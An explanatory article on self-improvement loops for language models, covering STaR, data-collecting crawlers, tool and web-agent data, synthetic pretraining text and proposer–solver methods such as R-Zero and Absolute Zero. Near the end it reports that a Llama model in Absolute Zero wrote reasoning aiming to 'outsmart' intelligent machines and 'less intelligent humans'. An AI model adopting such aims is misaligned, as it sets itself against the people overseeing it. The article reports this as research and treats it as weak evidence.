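# How language models improve by training on their own output: data acquisition, selection, optimisation and refinement as one loop

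## What a self-improvement loop is

Self-improvement means training a language model on material it helped produce. The model generates answers to problems, and sometimes the problems too. A check selects the answers worth keeping, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The updated model then starts the process again. Each pass is called a round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers in the field from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, though its search favoured recent work.

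Two worries drive the research: labels from human experts are scarce and expensive, and human feedback may provide little useful information once a model is about as good as the people marking its work. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons for handing more of the development process to the model. A stronger model could do the marking instead, but *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers of a model at the frontier of current capabilities have no stronger model to use.

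### From raw text to a model that answers

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights (its internal numbers) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models, whose data and code are openly released, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

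A model fresh from pretraining does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. To make such a model answer questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted dataset.

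The three main methods for training a model after pretraining differ in their inputs. Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses. Preference training typically takes a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. Reinforcement learning takes prompts and a way to score responses. The model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ettinger and colleagues used all three methods, in that order, for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Training the largest model took roughly 56 days, with about 47 spent on pretraining and its extensions and about 9 on everything afterwards. The fine-tuning data included synthetic examples with long reasoning traces, so training on model-written text is ordinary practice even without a self-improvement loop.

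Software produces an answer by drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The result is called a sampled answer, and sampling again from the same prompt may give a different one. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Researchers often call the model a policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over whole answers to a prompt, and training changes this distribution.

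Because answers vary, one sample says little about what a model can do. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to some problem are right. A single sample will probably fail, but ten independent samples have about a 40% chance of containing a correct answer, and a hundred have more than 99%. Drawing only k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses a steadier one: draw a larger number n (200 in that work), count the c correct answers, and compute

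pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. The measure matters for self-improvement because a filter can keep a correct answer only if one turns up among the samples.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A verifier is anything that decides whether an answer is right, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests (short programs that run code and compare its output with the expected result), a proof checker, or a trained model. When the verifier is a language model prompted to score or rank answers, researchers usually call it a judge. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checks that are guaranteed to be sound, whereas Song and colleagues apply it to a model marking its own answers.

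There is often no answer key. A common substitute is majority voting, which samples several answers to the same question and treats the most frequent final answer as correct. A pseudo-label is an answer treated as correct only because the model produced it or voted for it. Pseudo-labels can be wrong, and the more consistently a model makes a mistake, the more votes that mistake gets. A model's scores for its own answers can also serve as pseudo-labels, but they carry the added risk that models favour their own output, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes.

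### Four stages and an evaluation

Yang and colleagues divide the loop into four stages, each of which hands something on to the next.

| Stage | What enters | What happens | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The current model, with any outside sources such as web pages or a code interpreter | The model collects or generates candidate material | Raw data, good and bad together |
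| Data selection | The raw data | A scoring rule or a learned selector filters, ranks or weights it | A training set |
| Model optimisation | The training set and the current model | Training changes the weights | An updated model |
| Inference refinement | A prompt and the updated model | Search, feedback or self-correction improves the answer while the weights stay fixed | A better answer |

Evaluation runs alongside all four stages. It measures the model, the data and the outputs, and the results guide later rounds, for instance by showing which skills are lagging or whether further rounds still help.

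Inference refinement differs from the other stages because it leaves the model unchanged. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, calls a change from one model to the next self-improvement and a change from one response to the next self-refinement. Refinement becomes part of the loop when someone adds the refined answers to the training data.

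Yang and colleagues also set two conditions, autonomy and continuity. Autonomy means that nobody labels or corrects data by hand once the loop is running, which rules out preference training on fresh human comparisons. Continuity means that the process repeats and each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Self-Instruct, which has a fixed model write instructions and responses from a small set of seed tasks, generates and filters its data once and then trains once. Yang and colleagues therefore class its training step as a single offline update rather than a loop, although their survey covers the method. They present the complete system, in which a model runs every stage, as a direction the field might take, and note that most existing work concentrates on particular stages.

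### STaR, a simple complete loop

An early example shows most of the machinery at once. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), wanted a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Human-written reasoning, which they call a rationale, was expensive to collect. Questions with bare answers were plentiful. Their procedure turns the second kind of data into the first:

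1. Show the model about ten worked examples followed by a question from the dataset, and let it generate a rationale and a final answer.
2. Keep the rationale if the final answer matches the answer key.
3. Where the answer was wrong, try again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale arrives at that answer, keep it, but delete the hint, so that the training example reads as though the model had found the solution unaided.
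4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
5. Go back to the start with the fine-tuned model, and stop when performance levels off.

The first step is data acquisition, the matching against the key is selection, and the fine-tuning is optimisation. STaR has no separate refinement stage, though the hinted retry is the closest to one. In step 4, each round trains from the original weights to avoid overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), so gains carry over between rounds through a better set of rationales.

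The hint lets the model learn from problems it fails. A model that trains only on its successes gets no signal from those problems, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones. In the paper's test on adding two numbers, the version without hints generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. The version with hints learned several lengths at once.

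Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. On two-digit addition, one round with hints raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without written working. The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five choices each, and GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems.

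| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | not reported |

These figures are historical; Ettinger and colleagues report 96.2% for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. The useful comparison is within each column, where the same small model, with the same questions and answers available, did considerably better when it trained on its own filtered reasoning. On GSM8K, it used under 30% of the training problems because it never found an acceptable rationale for the rest, and hints added little.

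The main weakness of STaR's filter is that it checks only the final answer. A guess on a five-choice question is right about one time in five, so a worthless rationale can pass. When the sampling temperature was raised to collect more correct answers, those answers came with incorrect reasoning more often, and on arithmetic the written working became meaningless. The loop also requires a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on addition.

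Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote over several samples might replace the answer key, so that the method could run on questions alone. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places STaR in a line of methods whose later members include V-STaR, which uses the incorrect solutions to train a verifier, and R-Zero, which also trains a model to write the problems.

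### How much outside help "self" allows

Whether STaR counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. It counts under Yang and colleagues' definition, which allows teacher models, outside verifiers and reward models (trained models that score answers) as long as the loop runs without people. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use a much stricter definition, under which the model evaluates and refines its own generations "without external feedback" and any score must come from the model alone. This excludes STaR, which relies on an answer key. Song and colleagues also reserve the term for a model that verifies its own outputs, and speak of cross-improvement when a different model does the verifying. However, they cite STaR among methods in which "the same model" checks the answers, although STaR filters them by comparing them with the answer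 key.

An experiment in *RLSR* (2025) comes close to the strict sense. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, generated integration problems, solved them and judged its own solutions, with no outside validation or tools. It gained 8% over the base model, passing the 42% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then levelled off. The judge was an unchanged copy of the base model throughout, and the paper suggests that the judge's limits probably caused the plateau.

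Deng and colleagues grade self-improvement on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, humans collect and curate all the data. At level 2, "peer improvement", an external model such as GPT-4 supplies it. At level 3, the model gathers its own data but uses outside verifiers, and at level 5 it generates and curates everything, including images. Many methods mix these sources of data and verification, so a scale seems to describe them better than a yes-or-no label.

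Each time an answer key or a test suite accepts one answer and rejects another, it adds information to the loop that the model may have lacked. A model that consults only itself receives no such information. Huang and colleagues argue that because self-training cannot create information, any gain has to come from making better use of what the model already contains. Success with an answer key or a test suite is therefore weak evidence that a model can improve by consulting only itself. When a paper reports that a model improved itself, it matters what judged the answers to be correct.

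### Distillation and recursive self-improvement

Distillation usually trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. A round of it can look identical to a round of self-improvement, since both fine-tune a model on machine-written text. But in a self-improvement loop the updated model generates the next round's data, whereas in plain distillation the data keeps coming from the teacher and doesn't depend on what the student has learned. Under the broad definition, a loop may still include a teacher, for example to score the answers, so hybrids are common.

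Recursive self-improvement is an older and more ambitious idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design ever better machines, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s defined it as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. Liu and colleagues call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver", and recursive self-improvement requires the improver itself to get better.

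STaR mostly fails this test. Researchers supplied its answer key, hints and training recipe, which worked the same way in every round. The gains did compound somewhat, because a model that reasons better also writes better training examples for its successor. But the model never learned anything about how to run such a loop, and the gains eventually stopped.

Some papers draw this boundary elsewhere. Deng and colleagues call an ordinary loop recursive as soon as it repeats. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement mainly as AI speeding up its own research and development, but includes data-driven improvement among the mechanisms. Chen and colleagues use a stricter definition, separating "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the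 improvement process. By their reading, nearly all of the 1,250 papers they cover study the bounded kind.

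## Getting new training data from the web, from environments and from the model

STaR used a fixed set of questions and answers, but a loop that runs for many rounds will eventually need more data. Yang and colleagues describe three ways to get it. A model, or software that collects data for it, can select existing text, mostly from the web. The model can also act in an environment, such as a browser or a code interpreter, and record what happens, or it can write new text itself. These sources differ in the resources they require, the variety of their data, and whether that data can contain information the model lacked.

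### Choosing which web pages to fetch

Most pretraining text comes from web crawlers, programs that download a page, collect its links and follow them. Crawlers usually favour pages that many other pages link to. This is a poor guide to what helps a language model, and developers often discard over 90% of what a crawler brings back. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, moved the quality filter into the crawler itself:

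1. Start with a set of seed pages (10,000 random ones in their experiment) and collect their links.
2. Download each newly found page and score it with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise good pretraining text.
3. Add the scored pages to a queue, with the highest scores first.
4. Take the top 10,000 pages from the queue, add them to the training set and collect their links.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set holds 20 million pages.

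The method works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages. Yu and colleagues tested it by simulating a crawl of a stored snapshot of 900 million English pages. For each crawler, they pretrained a small model (411 million parameters) on 20 million of the pages it collected. They compared these models with an "oracle" model whose pages came from the top-scoring tenth of the snapshot.

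| Crawler | Pages crawled | Share of oracle performance |
|---|---|---|
| Follows link counts | 20 million | 69.5% |
| Follows link counts, best half kept | 40 million | 83.3% |
| Random | 20 million | 78.1% |
| Random, best half kept | 40 million | 87.7% |
| Craw4LLM | 20 million | 95.3% |

Craw4LLM kept 95% of the oracle's performance with 2.2% of the pages. In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that a crawler following link counts would need 96 million pages to match Craw4LLM, so Craw4LLM needs 21% as many. The 21% rises to 48% if we include the pages that Craw4LLM downloaded only to score them.

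A more efficient approach is to judge whole websites from a few pages. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found that differences between sites account for roughly half of the variation in quality scores. In his simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per site and then crawled the most promising sites in full collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per download as one that crawled every site to the same depth. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the number of downloads allowed grew.

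Both methods depend on the quality of their classifiers. Ostendorff found that the classifier behind Craw4LLM gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, a gap that is unlikely to reflect quality. The snapshot in the Craw4LLM experiment was all English, but on the open web such a crawler might favour pages in other languages even when they are no better. The classifier also stays the same as the model learns, so neither crawler can target the data a particular model lacks.

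### Using tools and live websites

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, the same model that STaR used, insert tool calls into ordinary web text. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. A few examples in the prompt showed GPT-J how to write a call. It proposed calls at likely places in the text, and software executed them. Many such calls are useless, so the researchers kept a call only if

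L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

Here L is the model's loss on the text after the call, which is the average negative log probability of the actual next tokens, with weights that fall to zero after five tokens. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The result therefore has to help beyond any hint in the wording of the call, and the threshold τ sets by how much. At τ = 1, a call that is kept makes the next few tokens at least 2.7 times as probable, on a weighted geometric average.

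Suppose a page reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Inserting a calculator call and its result, 0.29, just before the percentage makes "29%" much easier to predict. Few calls help that much, so raising the threshold τ from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of Wikipedia search examples from 207,241 to 13,944, and calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the original text with the surviving calls inserted. The resulting model beat the best version without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points on three sets of fact-completion questions. It used the question-answering tool, another language model trained to answer factual questions, on 98.1% of these questions, so much of the gain came from knowledge outside GPT-J.

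No one labelled the calls, because the existing text could be used to check them. But the rule tests only whether a result fits the text that follows, so it can keep a false result if the page contains the same mistake.

Toolformer's calls are single lookups. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a pipeline that collected whole sessions on live websites. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, was given the addresses of a million prominent sites. For each one, it either proposed a task that a visitor might want to do or rejected the site as unsuitable. It rejected 85%, leaving about 150,000. The same model attempted the tasks in a real browser and then, as the judge, used the task, the actions and the last page to estimate the probability r that the attempt had succeeded. The researchers defined the judge's confidence as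 2|r − ½|, which is 0 when r is ½ and 1 when r is 0 or 1.

Llama's verdicts matched human labels 81.7% of the time, close to the 82.6% of the best judge tested, GPT-4o. Agreement rose to 93.1% for verdicts given with full confidence, but 13% of the attempts that Llama labelled successful with full confidence had failed. It labelled 16.7% of the tasks this way. Trabucco and colleagues also discarded sessions with fewer than three actions and sessions that hit server errors, captchas or blocks. That left 7,463 sessions, about one for every twenty attempts.

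The data helped most where human examples were scarce. When only 32 human-demonstrated actions were available for training, adding InSTA data raised the share of correct steps by 89.5% on Mind2Web and 122.1% on WebLINX, two tests of web navigation (both relative increases). When all the human data was available, adding InSTA data made little difference on those tests but raised accuracy by about 150% on 500 held-out InSTA sessions. The InSTA result is weaker evidence because a single model had proposed and judged both the training and the test sessions.

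A revised version of the paper, *InSTA*, reports that a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reached a 56.9% success rate after training on the pipeline's data, beating the 235-billion-parameter model that had collected it. Filtering probably explains much of this, since the small model trained only on the large one's successes.

### Environments that models build

Real systems often restrict access, and nobody wants an untrained agent cancelling real orders. A language model can play the part of the system instead, but its simulations tend to contradict themselves. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, had models write each environment as a program, which then behaves consistently:

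1. A model reads existing collections of tasks and infers what kind of system each would need, such as the order database of an online shop.
2. It plans the system's data, rules and tools, and writes them as Python code. The finished environments have about 19 tools each on average.
3. One model sends 100 test requests, some of them deliberately invalid, while another inspects the code and the resulting changes. Environments that pass less than 85% of these tests are dropped.
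4. For each remaining environment, a model fills the database, writes tasks that fit it and writes functions that check the database after an agent has finished. The agent's reward is the share of these checks that pass.

Because the functions check the final state of the database, an agent can earn full reward with any sequence of actions that reaches the correct state. The procedure produced 191 environments at about $1 each and about 7,000 scenarios at about $0.06 each, for a total of roughly $640, excluding the cost of running agents.

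Song, Chang and colleagues tested the environments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its score on BFCL-v3 Multi-Turn, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, rose from 28.9% to 37.0% after it imitated sessions recorded by a larger model, then to 41.9% after reinforcement learning in the environments. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 37.6%, so the model could make much of the gain without a teacher's demonstrations. However, stronger models, including GPT-4.1, had written the environments. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained only 2.4 points from reinforcement learning alone.

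The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two systems from other groups that automate similar work. InfiniteWeb generates working websites along with tasks and scoring programs. AutoWebWorld represents each site as a fixed set of states and transitions so that software can list and check the possible paths.

### Text that the model writes

*Self-Instruct* (2022) used a plain pretrained model, GPT-3, to generate training tasks, each consisting of an instruction and one or more pairs of inputs and outputs. The process began with 175 handwritten tasks, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). The model wrote new ones, a filter removed poor or repetitive instructions, and the rest were added to the pool of tasks. Yang and colleagues report that this produced over 52,000 instructions,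 and that training GPT-3 on them raised its score on a test of unfamiliar tasks by 33 percentage points. Since GPT-3 had written the answers itself, the data probably taught it to respond to instructions more than it taught it new facts.

Magpie, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no seed tasks. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. Magpie gives such a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible user request. Magpie then submits this request as an ordinary prompt and records the answer. Because the initial prompt contains no topic, the variety of the requests depends on what the model learned in training.

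Another approach starts from real documents. In WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pretraining), which Maini and colleagues published in 2024, a model rewrites web pages in other styles, such as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers. Yang and colleagues report that pretraining on the original and rewritten pages together was about three times faster than on the originals alone.

WRAP relies on a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, removed this dependence, so that all the knowledge came from one fixed collection of documents:

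1. Convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and pair documents whose lists are similar enough.
2. Take a model already pretrained on the collection and train it to write the second document of a pair, d₂, when given the first, d₁. Formally, training maximises the sum of log p(d₂ | d₁) over all pairs.
3. Give this model random documents from the collection, have it write related ones, and pretrain a new model on the real and synthetic documents together.

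The results are more than paraphrases. For example, the model used a forum thread about coffeehouses in San Diego to write an essay on espresso machines and beans.

In the smaller of two experiments, models with 3 billion parameters each trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline read 10 billion tokens of distinct real text 20 times. The bootstrapped model read the same text 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens. An oracle model had 200 billion tokens of distinct real text. Synthetic data raised average accuracy on six question-answering tests by 2.32 points over the baseline, 42% of the oracle's 5.54-point gain. In the larger experiment, with a trillion training tokens, synthetic data raised accuracy by 0.84 points, 48% of the oracle's 1.73-point gain. The models in each experiment read the same number of tokens in the final training run, but the comparison leaves out the compute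 used to generate the synthetic text.

### How much synthetic text helps

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find out which kinds and proportions of synthetic text work. They compared rephrased web pages, in the style of WRAP, with newly written "textbooks" on topics taken from the web. They measured loss on varied English text the models had not seen.

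| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. For pages rewritten in a polished style, this share generally worked better than the even split that WRAP had suggested. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version gave no further improvement and was consistently worse for polished rewrites.

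The web text in these experiments was unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, and it might be smaller against a well-filtered baseline. Kang and colleagues also caution that low loss is not the final goal and that their trends need checking on much larger models.

Developers already use synthetic text on a far greater scale. The data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's model Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion multilingual text and 0.8 trillion code. Arcee drew the model's 17 trillion training tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the generated text went into that mix, it made up about two fifths of it.

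The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens that includes synthetic code reviews, rewrites, explanations and translations between programming languages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used controlled tests of prompts, generators and source texts to design FinePhrase, an openly available dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased text.

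*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, with an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on web text instead gave no valid answers until it had further training, and even then it scored at least ten points below the same model trained on the synthetic corpus. Kang and colleagues found no advantage in purely synthetic text, but they measured something different, which was how well models predict ordinary text. The corpus in *It's All Training* was designed to also cover the later stages of training, including those that teach a model to answer.

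### Cost, variety and new information

The papers count costs in different units, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Source | Cost of an example | Variety | Can it contain information the model lacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing web text | Low: about 2.3 downloads per page kept with Craw4LLM | As wide as the web, narrowed by the classifier | Yes |
| Environments | High: a session takes many model calls, and InSTA kept about 1 in 20 | Limited by the number of sites or environments | Yes, from outside facts or from computation |
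| The model's own text | Medium: a model must generate every token | Limited by the prompts and the model's habits | Only if the prompt supplies it |

Automation can greatly widen the variety of environments. InSTA covers 150,000 sites, while earlier datasets of human web sessions covered fewer than 200 popular ones. More environments may bring diminishing returns, though, since the first 20 gave the largest improvement in EnvScaler. Varied seed documents can also make generated text more varied. Near-duplicates made up 0.8% of the documents from Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, compared with 0.7% of real documents.

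The last column of the table rests on the point, made by Huang and colleagues, that self-training cannot create information. When a model writes freely, its output depends only on its weights, the prompt and random draws that reveal nothing about the world. If W is some fact about the world, θ the weights, x the prompt and y the output, then

I(W; y) ≤ I(W; θ, x),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is an instance of a standard theorem, the data processing inequality.

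An environment can overcome this limit because its response depends on something besides the model. A live website can return today's price for a flight, which the model could not work out by reasoning. A code interpreter contributes computation. A self-contained program's output follows from its source code, but the model often can't work it out in practice. For example, the standard procedure SHA-256 turns any sentence into a string of 64 characters. The sentence fully determines the string, yet a model is very unlikely to get it right without running the procedure. Yang and colleagues note that source code alone does not record the values of variables as a program runs, which branches it takes or which tests it passes. An execution trace can record all of these, including results that contradict what the model expected.

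EnvScaler falls somewhere in between, because the interpreter computes the consequences of each action correctly but language models invented the rules. A trace from a synthetic shop is accurate about that shop, but Song, Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the shop's logic may differ from that of real businesses. Practice problems that a model writes for itself have a similar limit unless something outside the model checks the answers.

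The inequality limits what generated text can contain, but rearranging information can still make it easier to learn. The bootstrapped model in the smaller experiment had the same 10 billion tokens of real text as the baseline but learned more from them. Rearranging also introduces mistakes. Automated fact-checking found errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from that experiment and 8.7% from the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. If a loop trains on such text without filtering it, those errors can carry over to the next round.

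## Models that write their own problems

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as a model improves. Once the model solves a problem every time, it learns nothing more from training on it, because there are no better and worse answers to compare. Proposer–solver training avoids this by having a model write new problems during training. One role, the proposer, writes a problem, and the other, the solver, attempts it several times. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty.

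Researchers often call this self-play, after programs such as AlphaZero that learned Go by playing against themselves. The analogy is loose because the rules of Go determine who has won, while a newly invented maths problem comes without a reliable answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers from the solver and treats the most common one as correct. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows only problems whose answers a Python interpreter can check.

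### How R-Zero and Absolute Zero work

R-Zero starts from two copies of the same pretrained model, one for each role. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer receives a fixed prompt asking for a new maths problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
2. The solver answers each problem ten times. The proposer trains for five steps on a reward that is highest when half of the answers agree.
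3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A problem enters the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on these problems. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

Both roles learn through GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each output's reward with those of others in the same group.

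Absolute Zero uses one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. Every task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. For example, if the program doubles a number, the solver in a deduction task sees the program and the input 4, and predicts 8. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output 8, and looks for an input that produces it. In an induction task, it sees pairs such as (1, 2) and (3, 6) with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden pairs.

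| | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| What the proposer receives | A fixed prompt | A task type with a few earlier tasks to differ from, or an earlier program that needs new inputs |
| What the solver receives | The problem | The program with its input or output, or example pairs with a description |
| Check on the problem | Correct format, and three to seven of ten answers in agreement | The program runs without errors, avoids risky packages and gives the same output twice |
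| Source of the correct answer | Majority vote | Python |
| Training | The roles take turns | Both roles update together |

Absolute Zero begins with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and builds its collection of tasks from there. Its labels are almost certainly right, but all its problems concern programs. R-Zero can cover any subject with short answers that software can compare. However, it has no direct way to detect contradictory problems.

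### What each proposer reward favours

Let a be the share of the solver's answers that match the majority answer. R-Zero's proposer earns

r = max(0, 1 − 2|a − ½| − |C|/B),

where B is the number of problems in the batch and |C| is the size of the group of similarly worded problems to which this one belongs. A badly formatted problem earns 0.

Absolute Zero uses the solve rate p, the share of the solver's answers that are correct according to Python:

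r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and r = 0 if p is 0 or 1.

Proposals that fail validation earn a negative reward. The next table compares the two formulas, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty.

| Share of answers counted as correct | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero favours problems whose solve rate, p, is one half. Huang, Yu and colleagues justify this with a result from earlier work that the solver's distance from the best possible solver is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

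Absolute Zero gives the most reward to the hardest problem that the solver manages at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe their target as moderate difficulty. Chance softens this preference. If the solver makes n attempts at a problem with a true solve rate of p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ,

since (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that every attempt fails and the proposer earns nothing. With eight attempts, for example, the average reward peaks at a solve rate of about 26%. More attempts would move the peak towards harder problems.

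The two measures also differ in kind, because R-Zero measures agreement rather than correctness. R-Zero's a can never be 0, since at least one answer always matches the majority. Suppose the true solve rate is 0. The proposer gets no reward if all ten answers give the same wrong number, but it gets the full reward if five answers are 12 and five are 15. A question that makes no sense may well split the answers like this.

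### Gains and ablations

R-Zero raised the average maths score of every model Huang, Yu and colleagues tried, but most of the gain came in the first round. The table below gives averages over seven maths benchmarks for four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The scores for the largest model come from the *R-Zero* project page.

| Parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
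|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| 8 billion | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 | not reported |

The conference version of the paper gives slightly lower scores for the largest model, 48.6 before training and 53.7 after. Larger models kept improving for longer, but all three that went through a fourth round finished that round below their best score.

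Absolute Zero trains continuously, so its results compare only the start and the end.

| Starting model | Code, before and after | Maths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
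| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

Maths improved more than code in every case, even though all the practice was on code. The 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 across the two subjects, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But these are pretrained models with a lot of easy improvement available. Self-play raised the general 7-billion-parameter model from 39.8 to 46.8, roughly matching the 46.7 that Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version reached through conventional training.

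Zhao and colleagues also report some worrying reasoning from the Llama model, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few odd passages are weak evidence of how a model would behave, but Absolute Zero, like STaR, checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that leads to it.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. R-Zero, which had the advantage of practising maths, scored 48.9 on the maths tests, while Absolute Zero scored 46.5.

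Training the proposer adds surprisingly little in Absolute Zero. Training only the solver lowered the general 7-billion-parameter model's average by 1.4 points. Hiding earlier tasks from the proposer lowered it by 3.0 points, and using only deduction tasks lowered it by 3.5, so variety seems to have mattered more than finding the right difficulty.

In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.1 on maths with the full method. The score fell to 44.4 with an untrained proposer, 45.8 without the repetition penalty and 47.4 without the filter. Removing the filter also lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7.

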